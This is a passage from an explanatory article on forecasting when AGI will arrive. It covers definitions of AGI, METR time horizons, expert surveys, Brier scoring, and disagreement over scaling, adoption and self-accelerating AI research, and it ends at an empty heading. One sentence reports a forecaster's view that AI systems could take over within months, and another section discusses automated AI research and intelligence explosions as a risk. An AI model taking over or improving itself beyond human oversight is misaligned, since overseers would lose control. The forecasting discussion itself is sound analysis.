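# How close are large language models to AGI? Forecasting when experts disagree and have been surprised

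## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Some computer scientists have argued that today's language models already qualify. Most forecasters think AGI has yet to arrive, and their dates range from 2027 to after 2100. The dates vary partly because forecasters often define AGI differently.

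The term AGI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The older goal had included physical skill. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, and common definitions narrowed to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial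 or natural. Forecasters mostly avoid this objection by specifying the work a machine must do.

### Language models, benchmarks and time horizons

Current forecasts depend heavily on the progress of large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, then to follow instructions, reason through problems in steps, and act as an agent that uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and the training process strengthens whatever led to a good result. This method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, according to Newsroom America's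 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A benchmark is a fixed set of graded tasks that researchers use to compare models. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that leading benchmarks often become less useful within two years of release because scores reach their ceiling. A percentage score also has no obvious meaning in human terms. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to provide a measure that does with the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

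METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. Each AI model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

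p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The quantity h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. An 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, and it is always shorter. With b = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

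A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for newcomers, who are more like a freelancer on the first day than an employee who knows the project.

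Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Individual horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon therefore rises from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

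By May 2026 the tasks had also become too easy to measure the best models well, and METR began to label readings above 16 hours unreliable. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Newsroom America reports that it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

### Four targets that go by the name of AGI

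The largest surveys of AI researchers use two targets. Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 published researchers in late 2023 for the research group AI Impacts (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The first target, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, full automation of labour, is reached when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is essential, such as jury service, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

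HLMI also has an older definition that is easier to meet. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) used the term for a machine that matches or beats an ordinary person in most professions. Forecast dates for HLMI in their sense should be earlier than those for HLMI in the AI Impacts sense.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of scientists, economists, industry figures and experienced forecasters. LEAP's definition of AGI, given in the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is the most exact of the four. It requires a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so at no more than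 five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. However, a footnote to the same article sets a higher bar, describing AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecast a narrower target, the superhuman AI researcher. A company has one when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone on the way to AGI matters to forecasters because such a system might build its own successors quickly. The group has a separate milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, for systems better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

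| Target | Whom the machine must beat | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts surveys) | Human workers, at every task | Included | Below human cost |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts surveys) | Human workers, in every occupation | Included | Below human cost |
| AGI (LEAP panel) | A 90th-percentile professional, on 90% of tasks in each desk occupation | Excluded | Up to five times human cost |
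| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | The best human AI researchers | Excluded | No stated limit |

Suppose a company builds a system that plans and runs AI experiments better than any human team, and keeps it for internal use. The system is excellent with text and code but misreads cluttered screens. It costs twenty times as much as a human for the same work, and it has no body. The system counts as a superhuman AI researcher because the company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. But it is not AGI in the LEAP sense, because it is too expensive, is not on sale, and cannot do the work of a designer who spends the day in visual software.

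Suppose the company then fixes the screen-reading, cuts the cost to three times that of human labour, and puts the system on the market, where it outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all their desk work. The system now meets the LEAP definition. It still falls some way short of HLMI, because it costs more than a human worker and can't rewire a house. It also falls short of full automation of labour, because it can't do an electrician's job.

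Real models are commonly uneven in this way. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

Wording can matter even when two targets look alike. Occupations consist of tasks, so HLMI and full automation of labour ought to arrive at about the same time. Yet the survey's combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have forecast adoption despite the instruction. The survey also asked the two questions differently. People who forecast full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made the difficulties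 more vivid.

Capability and its effects are also separate forecasting targets. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, its deployment in products and workplaces, and measurable change in society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The RAND text, most of which was drafted by language models, misapplies this distinction in one place. It describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, a condition the survey question excluded.

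### A timeline is a distribution

A careful forecast of AGI is a timeline, which gives, for every year, the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. Forecasters usually summarize a timeline by its 10% point, its median (the year by which arrival is as likely as not) and its 90% point. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland put these points at mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085 for the full automation of coding, though he has since moved to earlier dates. Reporting only the 2032 median would omit the 10% chance he gave to a date beyond 2085.

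Surveys reach such curves indirectly. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through them, and averaged the curves. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The combined median for HLMI was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. The researchers do not know which framing is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, and the published date of 2047 depends on that choice. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. For example, a gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come.

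In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, experts forecast separately whether most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, when. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they will. Supposing that they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because 2050 is conditional on eventual agreement, it is not the experts' overall median for AGI. If we read the answers as one person's view, the chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it does not pass 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065. Most panellists could also take years to agree that AGI exists after it has been built.

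### Calibration, accuracy and the Brier score

A forecast that gives an event a 70% chance is not wrong just because the event doesn't happen. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, each with a resolution, meaning a known outcome under rules set in advance. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking calibration takes a long record because results vary by chance. A perfectly calibrated person who says "70%" twenty times should expect 14 of the events to happen, but 12 or 16 would be unremarkable.

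A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing which events will happen, so calibration alone is not enough. The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Take five events of which four happen, and three people who forecast them.

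| Forecasts | Working | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for all five | (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 5 | 0.16 |
| 95% for the four that happen, 20% for the fifth | (4 × 0.05² + 0.2²) / 5 | 0.01 |
| 50% for all five | (5 × 0.5²) / 5 | 0.25 |

The person who says 80% each time is calibrated, since four in five events happen, but can't tell which one won't. The second person can, and scores 0.01 instead of 0.16. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecast that adds no information.

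Squaring the gap also means that forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance and announces a probability q. The expected score is 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q². That comes to 0.20 for announcing 100%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.16 for 80%, which is the lowest, and therefore best, expected score for any q. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so comparing two people is fair only if both answered the same ones.

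Forecasting tournaments apply that principle by having many people answer the same questions under the same scoring rule. A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators popularized the term through contests on geopolitics, mostly about events a few months away. Sarma and colleagues cite their finding that the pooled forecasts of skilled generalists can match or beat those of experts on well-specified questions. The LEAP panel includes superforecasters for this reason.

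### A single event that has not happened

These scoring methods don't apply directly to AGI. A rain forecaster gets hundreds of results a year, while AGI, under any given definition, arrives once, and its arrival has not yet settled any forecast. Dates that have passed can count against the people who named them, but they only weakly test people who spread their probability over decades. Someone who gave AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and sees the year end without it gets a penalty of 0.01 on that question, while someone who gave it 0.1% gets almost no penalty. Splitting a timeline into yearly questions does not help much, because the same event settles all of them.

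Sarma and colleagues therefore list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The existing evidence on calibration comes from substitutes, most commonly benchmarks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. This resembles an AGI timeline on a smaller scale, and METR can check it by measurement at the end of the year.

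Intermediate milestones serve the same purpose. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's early stages with measured quantities, long before its main prediction could be scored.

Revenue is another substitute. The AI Futures Project put the annual revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. It calculated that at this rate revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives the result some weight but says it is unclear what level of revenue would count as AGI.

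There is the same gap between a time horizon and the event being forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used time horizons to forecast the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they write that nobody knows what time horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

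## How far apart are the experts, and what divides them?

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Three years earlier, researchers answering the AI Impacts survey had estimated a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. Much of this gap of almost ninety years comes from comparing different targets, and some comes from the wording of survey questions. The rest comes from disagreement about how AI will develop.

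### Who expects AGI when

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, writes in its *FAQ* that the project has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. A year later, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, that date moved to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Grace and colleagues also report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so researchers as a group did not rule out the dates that AI companies were giving.

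The fourth survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Some of the answers were already out of date when they were published. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in the same month that the survey results appeared.

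The LEAP panel gave its AGI forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The superforecasters' median year was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050, and both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expect AGI much sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 by early 2026, but they note that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

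Leaders of AI companies give the earliest dates of any large group. Sarma and colleagues found that some expected AGI within one to four years, which in early 2026 meant 2027 to 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive who writes about technology, put their range at 2026 to 2029. The leaders rarely give a definition as exact as LEAP's, so it would be hard to tell in 2030 which of them were right.

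In November 2026, several independent forecasters moved their dates closer to the companies' after METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) collected these changes in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts said superintelligent AI could arrive in 2027. These people chose to announce that they had changed their minds, and Mowshowitz also covers the many who remain sceptical. No large survey has asked a fixed panel for AGI dates since the METR estimate.

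| Who | When they answered | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (1,714 answers) | Late 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers (774 answers) | Late 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
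| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | The site's own, easier criteria | About 2033 |
| Some AI company leaders | Early 2026 | AGI, loosely defined | 2027–2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

### How to read the LEAP figures

LEAP's date of 2050 isn't directly comparable with the other dates, because it assumes a condition that the experts gave only an 80% chance of being met. Allowing for that, the chance is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and a straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in about 2057. This is only a rough guide, because each figure is a median of separate answers and there may be no single expert who agrees with all of them.

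The adjusted figures are surprisingly cautious. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, while LEAP's experts in 2026 gave AGI a 40% chance by 2050, even though LEAP's target is easier and its experts had seen more than two more years of fast progress. One explanation is that LEAP asked when a majority would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be well after it does. Another is that AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. LEAP's panel also includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists.

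A different LEAP question led to a public correction. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But the panel had been asked what share of LEAP panellists would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was closest to what had happened.

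The probability a forecaster gives to the rapid scenario can differ greatly from the share of the panel they expect to choose it. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, because people will judge the same events differently. That person would answer 20% while giving the rapid scenario no chance. Another forecaster might answer 20% because they see a one-in-five chance that the whole panel will call progress rapid. We cannot tell from the average answer how many forecasters of each kind there were.

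Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, including the pseudonymous critic titotal, raised the problem in November 2025. The Institute then corrected its paper and its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But the error had already spread, and in December Wladawsky-Berger repeated the 23% as the probability of the rapid scenario itself.

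### How much of the gap is wording?

The wording of a question can shift the median forecast by more than the gap between LEAP's experts and the company leaders, which is about 20 to 30 years. In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the 50% date by 69 years. Grace and colleagues also found a difference of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so the effect was not limited to one sample.

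Whether a question fixes the years or the probabilities also has a large effect. This is easiest to see in the raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulated before any curve-fitting. The figures below are medians.

| Target | "In how many years is the chance 50%?" | "What is the chance within this many years?" |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% within 20 years; 50% within 40 years |
| Full automation of labour | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

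The typical researcher thus gave a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years under one form of the question and in 40 under the other, although AI Impacts assigned the forms at random. The same effect appears in questions about ordinary jobs, such as retail sales. Respondents asked how likely it was that retail salespeople would be automated by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

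Adamczewski argues that the survey should have a single headline result combining tasks and occupations. His version puts the median at 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He is only moderately confident that this is an improvement. He also found that other writers had cited the HLMI date, 2047, far more often than the survey's later date for full automation.

However, researchers still disagree widely when they all answer the same question. Among those who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away, and for full automation of labour they ranged from 20 to 200 years. By 2080, the fitted curves for full automation form two clusters. One group is nearly certain that it will have happened and another is nearly certain that it will not have, so an average of the two describes hardly anyone's opinion.

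LEAP found similar divisions on narrower questions. In 2025 it asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30%. The term "Millennium Prize problem" leaves little room for interpretation, so definitions cannot explain much of that gap.

Individual experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. Even assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median dates for a 25% chance and a 75% chance of AGI were 26 years apart, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Suppose one expert's forecast centres on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The variance between the forecasts is 100 and the variance within each is also 100, so the pooled forecast has a variance of 200 and a standard deviation of about 14 years. If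 the two experts agreed on a central date, the standard deviation would fall only to ten years.

### Are current methods enough?

Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether current methods can reach AGI, how quickly society will adopt AI, and how much AI will speed up its own development.

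The case for current methods rests on how regularly they have improved. Researchers have found scaling laws, under which a language model's prediction error falls by a roughly constant proportion with each tenfold increase in computing power. In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to reason before they answer, and building software that lets them use tools and carry on with long tasks. All four have worked so far. Todd still expected AI to be better at solving hard problems with known answers than at having new insights. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, where the gap turned out to be small.

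The best-known sceptics think that LLMs lack something which more training of the same kind won't supply. Their objections differ:

- Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that LLMs learn to imitate what people write. In his view, an intelligent agent has goals, acts in the world and keeps learning from the consequences, which an LLM does not do once its training ends.
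- Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that text is too thin a source for understanding the physical world. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what their actions will lead to.
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data. He favours combining them with explicit rules and symbols.
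- François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. A model that does well after seeing millions of similar examples has, on this view, shown skill but little intelligence.

Someone can accept all of this without expecting AGI to be far off. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI was years away, perhaps a decade, and Chollet said in 2025 that he had cut his estimate from about ten years to about five. Both doubt that current methods will produce AGI. A forecaster who agrees with them has to guess how soon somebody will find a better method, which might not take long given the money and talent in the field.

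The most widely quoted evidence of scepticism among researchers is a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey did not establish when they expected AGI by other means. It also predates the mathematical results of 2026, and "current approaches" has become hard to define. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems was a recent addition to LLMs when AAAI published the survey, and it is now central to how companies build them. People could disagree about whether its success is a success for scaling or the new idea that the sceptics said was missing.

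Mathematics also suits current methods unusually well, and the sceptics' case is stronger on memory and learning. Sarma and colleagues describe a test by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and others that divides human cognition into ten areas and scores AI against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with severe weaknesses in long-term memory. Employees get better at a job over months by remembering what went wrong. If AI can't do that, it may fall short of AGI in the LEAP sense however many theorems it proves. But the rise from 27% to 57% took a little over two years, so the test isn't evidence of a standstill.

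### How fast will use spread?

Economists who expect slow change often cite electricity. Sarma and colleagues estimate that American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before it raised productivity across manufacturing. Owners had to redesign buildings and workflows around the new motors before they saw much benefit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that organisations, laws and habits will limit the pace of change from AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, however good the models become.

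Those who expect faster change reply that software needs no new factories. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A capable enough AI system could also do much of the adaptation itself, such as rewriting a company's old software or training its staff. Early figures fit this view slightly better. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. But a technology can be widely used for years before it changes what an economy produces, and he adds that large effects on growth and employment have not appeared.

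Experts' forecasts of AI progress and economic growth are closer together than their AGI dates would suggest. In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Tetlock and co-authors (2026) compared economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but also expected the US economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with the usual medium-run forecast of 2.0%. If the extra half a percentage point lasted for a decade, the economy would end up about 5% larger than otherwise, a welcome gain but far smaller than people usually associate with AGI.

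On average, LEAP's experts give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% chance that it will matter more, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans. The second figure is higher than the 20% chance of agreement on AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians, but it suggests that some experts expect AI to transform society before most of the panel would call it AGI.

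The speed of adoption should have little direct effect on AGI dates, because the definitions mostly concern what machines could do. LEAP's definition is a partial exception because it requires the system to be on sale. Adoption also has an indirect effect, since revenue from customers helps pay for the next generation of models.

### Will AI research speed itself up?

The shortest timelines depend on a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help even more with the next ones. Tom Davidson's influential 2023 model of this process is based on how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how much more efficient training becomes. Sarma and colleagues report that, under many sets of assumptions, AI in the model goes from slightly speeding up research to fully replacing the researchers in only a few years.

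One of the two main objections is that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose thinking, coding and analysis take up 80% of the time on a research project, and waiting for experiments to run takes up the other 20%. Even if AI cut the 80% to nothing, the project would go only five times as fast, and any further speed-up would need more computer chips.

The other objection is that discoveries get harder. Suppose a year of work doubles the effective number of AI researchers. If the next doubling needs less than twice as much work, the larger workforce finishes it in under a year, and progress accelerates. If it needs more, the doubling takes longer than a year, and progress slows. Which is true is an empirical question, and the answer could change as AI improves.

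The 2023 survey has some indirect evidence on bottlenecks. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of each input. Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and least with half the researcher effort or half the progress in algorithms. If they were right, adding many automated researchers might achieve less than you would expect from their numbers. But unusually many people answered 0% or 100%, which made the survey team suspect that some had misunderstood the question. The effect of halving a human workforce is also a poor guide to the effect of multiplying it by a thousand.

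Experts' views on self-improving AI seem to depend partly on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Participants agreed that AI might improve itself repeatedly, but the academics were more doubtful that this would lead to explosive growth. With only 25 interviews, the contrast is suggestive at best. Company researchers may have better information because they see unreleased models, or they may share their employers' outlook.

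Until recently both sides argued mostly from models and analogies. METR's November 2026 estimate was one of the first direct measurements. According to a summary by Lifland and colleagues, it found that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This is strong evidence that AI helps AI research, but it does not settle whether the loop will keep accelerating. A doubling could be an early stage of the process in Davidson's model, or most of what a company can gain before it runs short of chips. The speed-up should keep growing through 2027 if the loop is real, and level off if there is a bottleneck.

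## Why might people who build AI misjudge how near AGI is?

The leaders of AI companies expect AGI sooner than any other large group does, and they know the systems better than almost anyone. But a person can be excellent at building AI without any practice at judging how far away AGI is, because nobody has seen it arrive. We defer to structural engineers about bridges because their judgement draws on thousands of bridges that stood or fell.

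### When expert intuition works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust, and to their surprise they mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as a form of recognition. A fire commander senses that a building is about to collapse because something in the scene matches earlier fires, even if the commander can't say what it is.

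Their conclusions support a simple argument about AI:

1. Sound intuition develops only where present signs reliably go with later outcomes, and where people get long practice with quick, clear feedback.
2. Judging the distance to AGI offers neither.
3. Skill at one task often fails to carry over to a neighbouring task.
4. So skill at building AI need not bring skill at dating AGI.

The first premise has good support. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. The first group mostly deals with predictable things and soon learns of its mistakes. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under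 conditions that researchers can specify.

AGI forecasting meets both of those conditions poorly. No one knows which signs appear five years before AGI and which appear fifty years before. A researcher who said in 2016 that AGI was thirty years off still doesn't know, ten years later, whether that was right. According to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI seems to share several features of fields where experts predict badly, though the group had not examined that evidence in depth.

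However, the second premise is too strong for shorter forecasts. Developers often train small models to predict how a larger one will perform, and they find out within weeks or months whether they were right. This is good practice for judging the next model, but much poorer practice for judging how many more models AGI will take.

Kahneman and Klein call the uneven skill in the third premise "fractionated expertise", and they think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at judging signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Professionals often don't recognise where their skill ends. An intelligence analyst gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, and the resulting confidence carries over to long-term ones, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. An AI researcher who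 has correctly predicted how the last three models would perform could become overconfident about AGI in the same way.

This argument is about intuition, so it applies less to someone who extrapolates measured trends. Kahneman and Klein accept that a statistical rule based on weak regularities can do better than both chance and unaided human judgement. But an outsider with the same data can apply the same rule. The argument removes one reason for deferring to builders, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, or whether their dates are too early or too late.

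### Tetlock's experts

Long-range political forecasting is Kahneman and Klein's main example of a task too irregular for expertise to develop, and their evidence is a study by Philip Tetlock. Beginning in the 1980s, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book that came out of the project, describes the method. Each question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock then scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

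The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. They barely did better than giving every outcome a one-in-three chance. Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, adds that the average expert did slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. The experts were also overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says events they considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

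Tetlock found that experts forecast no better inside their own specialism than outside it. Experience made no difference either, but their style of thinking did. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called "foxes", forecast better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, Collins reports, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as the rules of probability required, while hedgehogs moved only 19% as far. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that foxes did forecast better inside their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. Detailed knowledge may have given hedgehogs more ways to defend a favourite theory. If the same holds in AI, expertise could mislead researchers who are certain that scaling is enough, as well as those who are certain that neural networks can never reason.

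The study is less damning of experts than many summaries suggest. The experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so their expertise was worth something. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock helped the one-in-three baseline by choosing hard questions and ruling out silly answers, such as growth of a million per cent. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the experts had little reason to do their best, since they were anonymous, with no public winners or losers.

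Applying Tetlock's results from politics to AI is also risky. Experts predicted less accurately than a rule that assumed more of the same, which in politics usually means little change but in AI means that a steep trend continues. Someone who applied his lesson mechanically would trust the trend over the experts, and could arrive at an earlier date than most of them give. AI experts have also had a measured advantage over superforecasters on questions about AI progress.

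### Which way would the biases push?

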